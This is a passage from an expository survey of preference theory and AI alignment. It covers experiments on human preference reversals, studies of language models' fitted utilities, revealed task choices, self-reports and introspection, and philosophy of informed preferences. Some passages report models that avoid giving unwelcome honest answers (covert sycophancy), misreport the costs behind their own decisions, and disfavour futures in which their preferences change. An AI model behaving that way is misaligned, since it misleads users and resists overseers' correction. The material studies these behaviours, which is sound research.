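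Such a machine's preferences can be complete and transitive, but they violate the continuity axiom, and no ordinary utility function represents them. Taken literally, absolute priority would make the machine give up any amount of useful work to avoid the slightest chance of disobedience, so a practical version would have to ignore very small probabilities. But the principal has to do very little under this rule. Her instruction determines whether the machine should shut down, and Ines can tell a program to stop without knowing what an hour of sedation is worth to her.

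## Experiments on whether people and language models know what they prefer

A program that asks Ines how much she values an hour of sedation may get a different answer from one that watches which treatments she picks. How far a designer should trust either method depends on whether people's statements match their choices and whether their choices are consistent with one another. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on these questions since the 1970s, and researchers have recently begun to run similar ones on language models.

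### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had a high chance of a modest prize, and the other had a low chance of a large one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later used a typical pair. The safe bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average the bets pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85.

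Many people chose the safe bet over the long shot but asked a higher price for the long shot when they priced the bets one at a time. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Suppose someone would sell the safe bet for $3.50 and the long shot for $5. Her prices imply that she values the long shot more, so she should choose it. If she chooses the safe bet, her choice contradicts her prices.

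Grether and Plott suspected that the psychologists had produced this result by accident, for example by using imaginary stakes or confusing people. In 1979 they published an experiment designed to rule out such explanations, but the reversals persisted, even with real money at stake.

A person who shows a reversal may still have a settled ranking of the bets and be bad at pricing them, perhaps because naming a sum in dollars draws her attention to the $16. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also having people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. They traced only about a tenth of the reversals to circular choices, and about two thirds to people pricing the long shot higher than their own choices implied. So most people's choices fit a single ranking. But people could also produce this result if they had no ranking in advance and worked one out when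 asked, in a way that depended on the question.

### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found stronger evidence for the second interpretation in 2003. They had 55 business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each of several products at that price, and then the most they would pay for it. The fifth of the students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

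Yet nearly all of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, a ranking most people would consider sensible. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". A student can know that she prefers the keyboard to the trackball without knowing how either compares with money, and the first number she considers may set the level of all her prices. Her later answers will be consistent, so a test of consistency won't reveal that a different number would have produced different prices.

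The effect may be less general than it first seemed. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012, they found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

People can also be wrong about a choice they made a few seconds ago. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

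The participants may still have preferred the faces they originally picked, since a person can have a mild preference and soon forget which face it was for. But the experiment shows that people can give fluent reasons for a preference without any access to what produced their choice. In a follow-up published in 2014, people who had received the wrong photograph became more likely to pick the face in it when they saw the pair again. This is a problem for a machine that learns preferences by asking, because telling people what they prefer, or getting them to explain it, may change the preference.

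### Plott's reply and a test of it

Plott, who had helped to confirm the reversals, proposed in 1996 that people have stable tastes but must discover them through experience. On this hypothesis, inconsistent choices are typical of beginners and should become rarer with practice and feedback. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) cite some support for it in *Preference Discovery*. In one earlier experiment, people made the same kind of risky choice repeatedly. They kept violating expected utility theory while they saw no results, but did so less often once they saw how their choices turned out.

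Delaney and colleagues asked what happens if Plott is right and people must give something up to try things. In 2018, 646 people completed their online game. In each round, a player had 3 or 6 units to spend on bread and invented fruits. Bread always earned 65 points per unit. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but at first the player saw only a guess that could be wrong by up to 25 points, or 49 in some versions. Once she bought a unit of a fruit, the software showed her that fruit's true value.

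Suppose a fruit is really worth 75. The chance that a player's guess is below 65 is 29 per cent with the smaller error and 39 per cent with the larger one. A player with such a guess may buy bread whenever the fruit is on offer and never find out that she is losing 10 points per unit. A fruit worth 55 is equally likely to get a guess above 65, but a player who buys it because of that guess learns after one purchase that the guess was too high. Over time, players correct the guesses that are too high and keep many of those that are too low.

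The results followed this pattern. Players reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds. They learned most of the values but not all, and their losses from fruits they hadn't tried fell over time without reaching zero. They were more likely to miss fruits that seldom appeared, had low guessed values or were offered beside more attractive ones. Players with smaller budgets or fewer rounds also learned less.

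Because the experimenters assigned the values, the game can't show whether people have fixed tastes outside the laboratory. It does weaken an argument economists sometimes make, that stable choices are a sign that a person has found out what she likes, because someone who has stopped trying new things also chooses consistently. The game also made learning very easy, since a single purchase revealed the exact value. A new food may take several meals to judge, and nobody can quickly try out two careers to compare them.

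### Telling a machine what one wants, or showing it

People increasingly instruct AI agents to act for them, so it matters whether their instructions or their past choices are the better guide. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, using online sessions held between February and April 2026. They analyzed data from 267 adults in the United States.

Each participant first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. While her choices were still on the screen, she wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for her. Next she decided whether the agent should use her instructions or her earlier choices. Finally she made 13 new choices herself. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, predicted the new choices once from her instructions and once from her earlier choices. Her bonus could depend on any of these sets of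 decisions, so she had a reason to take each step seriously.

| What the model received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her earlier choices | 73% |

The difference between instructions and choices is statistically clear but small, about 0.4 of a question out of 13. The instructions contained so little information that two well-chosen earlier decisions were enough to match them.

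The last line of the table suggests that people knew what they preferred but had trouble putting it into words. Words could convey nearly as much as the choices did, but people's instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546 and referred much more often to expected value.

Predictions were less accurate for people with unusual patterns of choice. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. This violates the independence axiom, because the second pair of options is the same as the first with both chances divided by four. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such patterns in each person. Each additional pattern lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 percentage points and from choices by 2.6.

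Participants were also poor judges of which source would serve them better. Among those for whom one source was more accurate, 56 per cent picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The problem was mistaken expectations rather than carelessness, since 82 per cent picked a source they expected to do at least as well as the other.

Ellis and Huang repeated the predictions with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar results, except when the model had both a person's instructions and their choices and the two pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 per cent of the time.

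The experiment measures success by a person's later choices, which works well enough for lotteries. In other cases, such as a daily smoker who wants to quit, the instructions might be a better guide than later choices.

### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, so fatigue and memory of earlier questions don't affect the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method to look for consistent preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and had the models pick the better of two. They asked each question several times with the outcomes in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose one over the other.

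They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x with probability 0.84. If both variances are 2, the probability falls to 0.69. Only some pairs need testing, because the fitted numbers predict the rest.

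This worked better for more capable models. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. They also came closer than smaller ones to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

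Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered as if one life in Japan were worth about ten in the United States. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly. The more strongly a larger model held a preference, the lower it tended to rate a future in which that preference had reversed. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will protect their goals, although these models only rated descriptions and had no chance to do so.

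The researchers fixed the list of outcomes beforehand, so the low rate of cycles is a real finding, unlike a utility function written down for a wind-up toy. But it doesn't show what the ranking is based on. A program that always picked the outcome with the longer description would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit it perfectly. The open questions count against a rule that crude. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple formula applied to a large model's internal activity could recover most of its fitted utilities. The information is therefore present inside the model, but it may play no part in the choice, and the model may not be able to report it.

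### Answers that change with the question

If a model's answers depend on wording, the utilities fitted to them may reflect how the questions were asked more than what the model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options and surrounding the questions with computer code. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. They report these checks only for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

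The order of the options is a harder problem. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it will pick x half the time and y half the time when asked in both orders, and the fitting procedure will give the two outcomes equal utility. Averaging over both orders is sensible when a habit of picking the first option partly hides a preference, but when there is no preference, it makes the habit look like indifference. Forced choices also hide any gaps in a model's ranking, as they did with Clara's.

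*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies in a related task, in which a model reads a description of a person and judges what that person would prefer. The answers varied with the form of the question and the model used. This is only indirect evidence about *Utility Engineering*, whose models weren't answering on anyone else's behalf. The paper reasonably adds that people's answers also shift with wording, so a designer needs to know whether a model is less consistent than the people it replaces.

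### Models that have to do what they choose

Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly measuring stated preferences, because the model doesn't receive what it chooses. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made models start on the task they chose. They tested 20 models from ten companies. The most capable were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have appeared since, but these three are much more capable than GPT-4o.

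In one experiment, the models chose between questions to answer, most of them from the website Quora. In another, they chose between professional tasks from nine industries. In a third, they chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as alphabetizing 20 or 40 words.

The models had many preferences in common. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgements. They chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the fitted scores, a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would avoid the uncomfortable one about 86 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids having to disappoint users rather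 than flattering them.

Almost every model's favourite questions were ones the researchers had built from what models write when free to write anything. The researchers interpreted this as a taste for leisure. Another possible explanation is that the models chose the questions whose answers came to them most readily. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, the models have this preference under either explanation.

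More capable models again tended to be more consistent. For the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's capability and the logarithm of its rate of cycles was −0.67. Many models strongly favoured the option in the first or the second position, and without the six most biased models the correlation was −0.60. For the professional tasks, the correlation without the most biased models was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with the 13 remaining models.

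Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because cyclical choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Those figures are the right ones for describing how a model behaves. But a weak model's habit of picking the first option may hide a preference among the tasks, so the filtered figures are more informative about whether it has one.

It is less clear that these choices have consequences for a model as a bet does for a person. A person who picks the wrong bet loses money she wanted, whereas a model that picks alphabetising has to alphabetise, which is a bad outcome for it only if it already dislikes the task. Still, the design removes one way statements and behaviour can differ, since the model has to do the task it names. Earlier work suggests this matters. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions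 they choose, and a 2026 study in which models stated nearly identical values but often behaved differently.

### Reported costs and costs fitted to decisions

A model could choose consistently and still be unable to report the preferences behind its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical diagnosis. Their models read a description of a patient and diagnosed a disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In separate conversations, the models estimated the probability of the disease and reported how bad they considered each kind of mistake.

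Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 0.1. It counts a false alarm as costing 1, a missed disease as 4 and a deferral as 0.5. The expected costs are:

diagnose: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

rule out: 0.1 × 4 = 0.4

defer: 0.5

The model should rule the disease out. If it assigned a loss of 10 to a missed disease, ruling the disease out would have an expected loss of 1.0, and the model should defer. With enough cases, researchers can estimate the losses that best fit the model's probabilities and decisions, allowing for noise in its choices.

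Yamin and colleagues did this for four diagnostic problems. They then checked how many of each model's decisions followed from the costs it had reported and how many followed from the fitted costs:

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning described its own policy worse than chance, since picking one of the three actions at random would match a third of the decisions on average. All the models overstated how much worse they treated a missed disease than a false alarm. Asking them for the costs with a particular patient in mind didn't consistently help.

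The fitted costs have an advantage because the procedure chose them to match these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero is enough to match that behaviour. The score of 82 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of a considered trade-off than it sounds. The fitted costs did have some predictive use. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to apply, the change in the fitted costs accounted well for the change in results, with a correlation of 0.91.

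They also found that a model's trade-offs depended on what else was in the prompt. When the prompt included a probability of disease, even the model's own earlier estimate, between 85 and 100 per cent of its decisions followed from a single set of costs. But the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost than the one that had fitted their earlier decisions. Like the people who priced bets one way and chose between them another way, a model can be consistent within each kind of question but inconsistent across them. It might have a single preference that one format distorts, or a separate disposition for each format, and we can't tell which from the decisions alone.

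Telling a model what to prefer was only partly effective. Its fitted costs usually moved towards the ones it had been given, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and in 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. Ines could therefore tell a program exactly how she weighs relief against risk and still get advice based on different weights.

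### Training in a preference and asking for it

All the experiments on stated and revealed preferences are limited because nobody independently knows what the subjects actually prefer. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by giving it a preference and then asking it what that preference is. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*.

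The researchers invented 100 decision makers, each facing one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, he would prefer bright flats with low ceilings. He would give up a tenth of the range in natural light only if the ceiling were lower by more than a fifth of the range in ceiling height. The researchers trained the models on 50 of each character's choices, without including the weights.

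After this training, the weights that best fitted the models' new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the true weights, so the models had learned the preferences. Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The untrained models' answers were almost unrelated to these weights, which rules out common-sense guessing as the explanation.

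When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation anyone has found between the weights people report and the weights people use. The training also improved the models' reports about new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This result is harder to interpret because common sense about what a character would like could shape both the choices and the reports.

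Plunkett and colleagues leave open how the model produces correct reports. It may examine whatever drives its choices and describe it, or the training that taught it to choose like Macbeth may have separately taught it to say the right things about Macbeth. The reports would be equally accurate in both cases. But if the model learned the choices and the descriptions separately, a later change in how it chooses might leave its descriptions unchanged and wrong. It is also unclear whether a preference that a model has learned to act out for Macbeth is the model's own.

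### Looking inside for the source of a report

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart. They repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's choices, and grounded if it also comes from the same internal process as the choices.

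They first found that the ability to choose develops before the ability to report. After 1,000 steps of training, the choices of the largest model (32 billion parameters) correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it was supposed to learn, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. After 3,000 steps the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The smaller models learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting the trained preferences. Two of them reported weights that tended to be the opposite of the ones they used.

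The 32-billion-parameter model at 1,000 steps is perhaps the clearest case so far of a system with a fairly consistent preference that it can't describe. Its choices follow a ranking close to the intended one and fit a utility function well, but its description of that ranking is mostly wrong. So an agent can have something close to a coherent objective without satisfying the known-preference assumption, at least if a preference is a disposition to choose and knowing it means being able to report it. But the early reports were much better when Atkinson and colleagues let the model reason in writing before it answered, though they checked this in only one training run.

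A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and how accurately it reports a preference seems to depend on which layers store that preference. In the later version of the model, the preference was stored five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of a model that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. To test this, they took a 40-layer model that had failed to report its preferences and restricted training to its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

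They then built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the choices of one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For every model, they measured how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. They confirmed this difference by switching parts off. In the accurate reporters, a small number of the parts that mattered most for one task restored much of the training's effect on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts for the same effect.

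This is better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone because it concerns what causes the report. But the finding holds for groups of models, and the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. Some accurate models had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model could be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences correctly through a process unrelated to how it chooses.

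Researchers have partly repeated the result on another family of models. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-4 reported its trained preferences well and stored them in early layers, but its reports didn't lag behind its choices as they had in Qwen3. Nobody has yet applied the internal test to the largest commercial models, whose workings only their developers can inspect. The trained preferences were also simple weighted sums of five features. A model's preference between, say, finishing a task and obeying an instruction to stop may not have this form, and researchers would have no true weights to check its answer against.

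## Which preferences should count when people do not know what they want

Researchers who train a preference into a language model choose how much weight each factor gets, so they can check the model's reports of its preference against those weights. An assistant has no such record of a person's preferences, and the person may not know how much weight they give each factor. The assistant still has to choose which of the person's wishes to act on.

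Suppose Hugo, a translator who works from his city flat, asks his AI assistant to give notice on the flat and sign a two-year lease on a remote cottage. He has never lived alone in the country but feels sure that he will love it. The assistant has handled his calendar and messages for years, and it correctly predicts from them that he will be lonely by January and wish he had never moved.

### Six things an assistant could aim at

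Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system. For Hugo's assistant, they might work out like this:

| Target | What the assistant does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Signs for any remote cottage, even a damp one | Literal obedience can defeat the point of a request |
| Expressed intentions | Finds the kind of cottage he has in mind and signs | The intention may rest on a mistake |
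| Revealed preferences | Notes that he sees friends four evenings a week, and may hold back | People often choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | Doesn't sign, because he wouldn't want the lease if he knew how January would go | Someone has to correct the preferences he actually shows |
| Interest or well-being | Weighs his health, security and friendships, and probably doesn't sign | An act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong |
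| Values | Follows moral principles about when to override a request | Someone has to choose the principles |

Gabriel favours values as the target because principles can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Under this principle, the assistant would probably sign.

People who still want to base artificial agents' goals on preferences usually defend using informed preferences. Acting on these seems to respect Hugo's own wishes without holding him to his mistakes.

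### Preferences under better conditions

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour, which may rest on false beliefs or careless thinking, from their "true" preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he defined true preferences as those a person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. The person's own wants remained the final measure of their good, though he left out malice, envy and the like when adding up different people's preferences. One relevant fact is that Hugo will be lonely by January. If knowing it would make him prefer the flat, then on Harsanyi's view the assistant should not sign.

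The philosopher Peter Railton asked what a fully informed person would want his actual self to want. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated and would have trouble digesting milk, so a fully informed version of him would want him to want clear fluids. The informed version acts as an adviser and needn't share the actual person's situation or tastes. Suppose a Hugo who knew everything about solitude had learned to enjoy it and would choose the cottage for himself. He could still advise the actual Hugo, who hasn't learned to enjoy solitude, to keep the flat.

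Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, idealised preferences much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), because he was looking for the initial goal of a superintelligent machine. The machine would act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree and can be predicted.

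Yudkowsky's proposal is meant for humanity as a whole, not for individual tenancy decisions, but applying it to Hugo could give a different result from following his own extrapolated preferences. Extrapolated people might agree that machines should let adults make mistakes they can recover from. In that case the machine would sign the lease, even though an extrapolated Hugo would not have asked for it.

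### Learning in a different order

All three proposals assume that better conditions would lead a person to one definite set of preferences. But people react to new information based on what they have already learned, so the same information may lead a person to different preferences depending on the order in which they learn it.

Hugo could find out whether he wants to live in the cottage by spending a summer and a winter there. If he starts with the summer, he comes to love the place and puts up with the winter for its sake. He then ranks the cottage first, a house in a nearby village second and his flat third. If he starts with the winter, he is miserable, and the following summer doesn't win him over. He then ranks the village house first, the flat second and the cottage last, although he has lived through one summer and one winter in both cases.

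A defender of idealised preferences can reply that only preferences that come out the same in every order of learning should count. Both of Hugo's rankings put the village above the flat, so the assistant can suggest the village. It can't say whether an informed Hugo would prefer the flat or the cottage. This reply is sensible, and it gives Hugo an incomplete ranking like Clara's. The more orders the assistant considers, the fewer preferences are likely to hold in all of them.

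One could also object that Hugo needs only the facts, which a careful description of both seasons would give him, and not a particular history of moods. A description is adequate for the heating bill and the distance to the shop, but less adequate for loneliness, because someone can hear loneliness described accurately and still fail to take it seriously.

### An adviser too unlike the person advised

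If some things can only be known by living through them, a fully informed adviser must have lived through a great deal. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single person could. Part of the experience of living in a closed community, for instance, is not knowing any other way to live. Someone who remembers a hundred other lives can't have that experience. The adviser could forget the other lives first and recover the memories later, but it is unclear why the adviser would then be a reliable judge.

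Sobel also worried that such an adviser might look on an ordinary life as we would look on our own after severe brain damage, and think his actual self better off dead. Defenders could require the adviser to be benevolent, but this would make the account circular. A benevolent adviser wants what is good for Hugo, which is what the account was supposed to explain in terms of the adviser's wants.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questions whether a fully informed version of a person has authority over the actual one. To absorb so much information, Hugo would need a different memory and imagination, and probably a different temperament. Those traits would affect what matters to him. The actual Hugo may reasonably ask why he should defer to someone with his name and past but a different outlook.

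In practice, most advice requires far less than full information. If Hugo wrongly believes that a bus runs past the cottage, we can tell that he would want to be told without imagining a fully informed version of him. Restricting the adviser to information that bears on the choice avoids many of Sobel's and Rosati's difficulties. It also weakens the theory, because someone has to decide which information bears on the choice and how vividly Hugo should take it in.

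### Values in the choice of conditions

Most versions of the repair require calm reflection, full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have or to act on. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge at more emotional times. Hugo may think he was most honest with himself on the evening he lost his temper with the traffic and decided to leave. An assistant that discounts that evening because he was upset has taken a position on how he ought to make decisions.

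*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about attempts to "launder" preferences by removing the effects of bias or addiction. It argues that the theory of preference doesn't define full information or specify when a choice should not count, so economists who draw these lines rely on ideas about human flourishing from outside the theory. Gabriel adds that people who are well informed and reason well may still have harmful aims. A well-informed man could devote his life to counting blades of grass, harming his health and relationships. Some philosophers call that irrational, but they disagree about which aims reason requires.

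Hugo's meta-preferences could set the conditions. If he wants to make large decisions slowly, the assistant can hold him to that without imposing anyone else's values. But Franklin and colleagues think a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so someone still has to weigh one against the other.

The objection is also no reason to take Hugo's request at face value, since that would privilege the conditions in which he happened to ask. The argument shows that idealisation is not a neutral way of finding out what someone wants, but it leaves open whether some conditions are better than others. Most people would agree, for example, that it is better to sign a lease sober than drunk.

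### A rational agent inside the person

Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to recover the preferences underneath. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's preferences before they can lead to action. Psychology provides no evidence of such an agent.

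A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Even with complete information, full attention, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control, he may still want cake more when he sees it first, because desires can depend on how we come across things. If so, removing his errors doesn't produce a single ranking of cake and fruit.

Hugo wants the cottage when he is sitting in traffic on wet evenings, and the flat when he is with his friends on Sundays. He might keep wavering even after all his mistakes were corrected. In that case, an assistant that refused to sign because of what he "really" wants would be relying on a ranking he doesn't have.

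Defenders can answer that they don't need an inner agent, because they can correct a particular false belief and predict how the actual person's preference would change. This is a good answer in the case of the missing bus. But it gives no reason to expect that people would have a complete and consistent ranking once all their errors were corrected, and economists need such a ranking to calculate which policy serves people best. The experiments on choice and pricing don't settle whether people have one.

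Sugden has proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without first deciding what people really prefer. An assistant built on this idea would show Hugo the terms of both leases and sign the one he chose.

### When people learn to want less

People adjust their wishes to what they think they can get. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation more easily than someone who grew up in better circumstances. Philosophers call these adjusted wishes adaptive preferences. An AI system that satisfied them could help keep people in the circumstances that produced those preferences.

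Suppose Hugo asks for the cottage because his friends have stopped calling and he no longer expects company anywhere. He may already know what winter there is like, so more information might not change his request. Or suppose he hates the first winter but is content by the third because he has given up on company. Whether he would "reject the cottage after trying it" then depends on when someone asks him.

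If Hugo's later contentment settles the matter, almost any hardship that people get used to becomes acceptable. But dismissing every preference that circumstances have shaped would leave hardly any. Telling a good adjustment from a bad one requires a standard other than his earlier or later preferences. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. An assistant could ask whether Hugo would have a real chance of friendship in either place, however little he now expects it.

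### Four theses without preferences at the centre

If idealisation needs outside standards anyway, one might as well aim at those standards directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which objects to each of the four "preferentist" theses.

They object to the first because people systematically depart from maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and because a preference explains little when it ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Hugo might prefer the cottage because he needs quiet for his work or because he is furious with his landlord. The ranking is the same in both cases, but if the landlord changed, Hugo would still prefer the cottage only if his reason was quiet. They propose that AI systems model a person's choice in three steps. The person judges the options by several separate concepts, such as quiet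 and friendship, weighs those judgements against one another where possible, and then decides.

The second thesis makes maximising expected utility the standard of rationality. Besides the arguments about gaps in a ranking, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many utility functions are too complex for anyone to maximise, and that the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. For example, it can help Hugo find the cheapest cottage but not decide whether solitude is worth having.

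They see a danger in building an assistant that maximises one score across all its tasks. Suppose it gets 10 for arranging a move and 4 for helping someone think through a decision. In a single conversation, it does the task Hugo sets. But if it adds up its scores over many conversations, it gains 6 by persuading him to ask for a move instead of help with deciding. They propose that an assistant rank outcomes within a task and leave different tasks unranked, so that it has no steady reason to steer him towards either task. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

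The third thesis makes one person's preferences the assistant's target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution when people's preferences change only because they learn. But a hard winter might change what Hugo cares about without making his old or new ranking better informed than the other. In that case, his preferences don't determine what the assistant should aim for.

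The fourth thesis extends this to many people, and its main theoretical support is a theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose that every person and the machine obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that all the people have the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers x to y whenever everyone does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, but this requires a way to compare different people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's preferences are complete enough for the theorem to apply, and they think that no developer has the incentives to build an impartial planner for humanity. They also warn against adding up whatever answers a survey collects. Even if most users said they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted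 stories, that wouldn't show that the model should do it, and it may be fairer to give the copyright holders a veto.

These objections are fairly independent. Someone who counts idealised preferences could accept the first two, allow gaps in the ranking, and still hold that an assistant should serve what Hugo would want on reflection. Only the objections about changing and conflicting preferences challenge that view.

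### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person prefers. It recognises that some choices are hard and doesn't pretend to know the best answer. It respects the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people and may refuse to help harm them.

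On this standard, the assistant would tell Hugo what it expects to happen in January and why. It could suggest that he rent a cottage for one winter month before he gives up the flat. If his sister relies on him to collect her children from school, it would mention that too. If he still wanted the lease, it would probably sign. On Harsanyi's view, it would instead treat his insistence as another mistake to correct for.

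They argue that developers already work towards such standards without describing it that way. The people who compare a language model's responses during training usually judge which one is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one they would like for themselves.

The ideal leaves open how hard the assistant should try to dissuade Hugo, and whether it may wait until morning before sending the notice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect negotiation to settle such questions. When the parties can't agree, a system could follow norms they would have agreed to. People can each use a system that follows their own goals if it hardly affects anyone else. Disagreement is most dangerous when a system can seriously harm others, and for those systems Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope for political agreement on at least some minimum safety standards.

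### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want machines to represent values together with the reasons for them, which they call "thick" representation. Preferences are too thin because they mix values with habits, addictions and social pressure. Written principles are often no better. A system told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions, and the instruction alone doesn't determine which is right.

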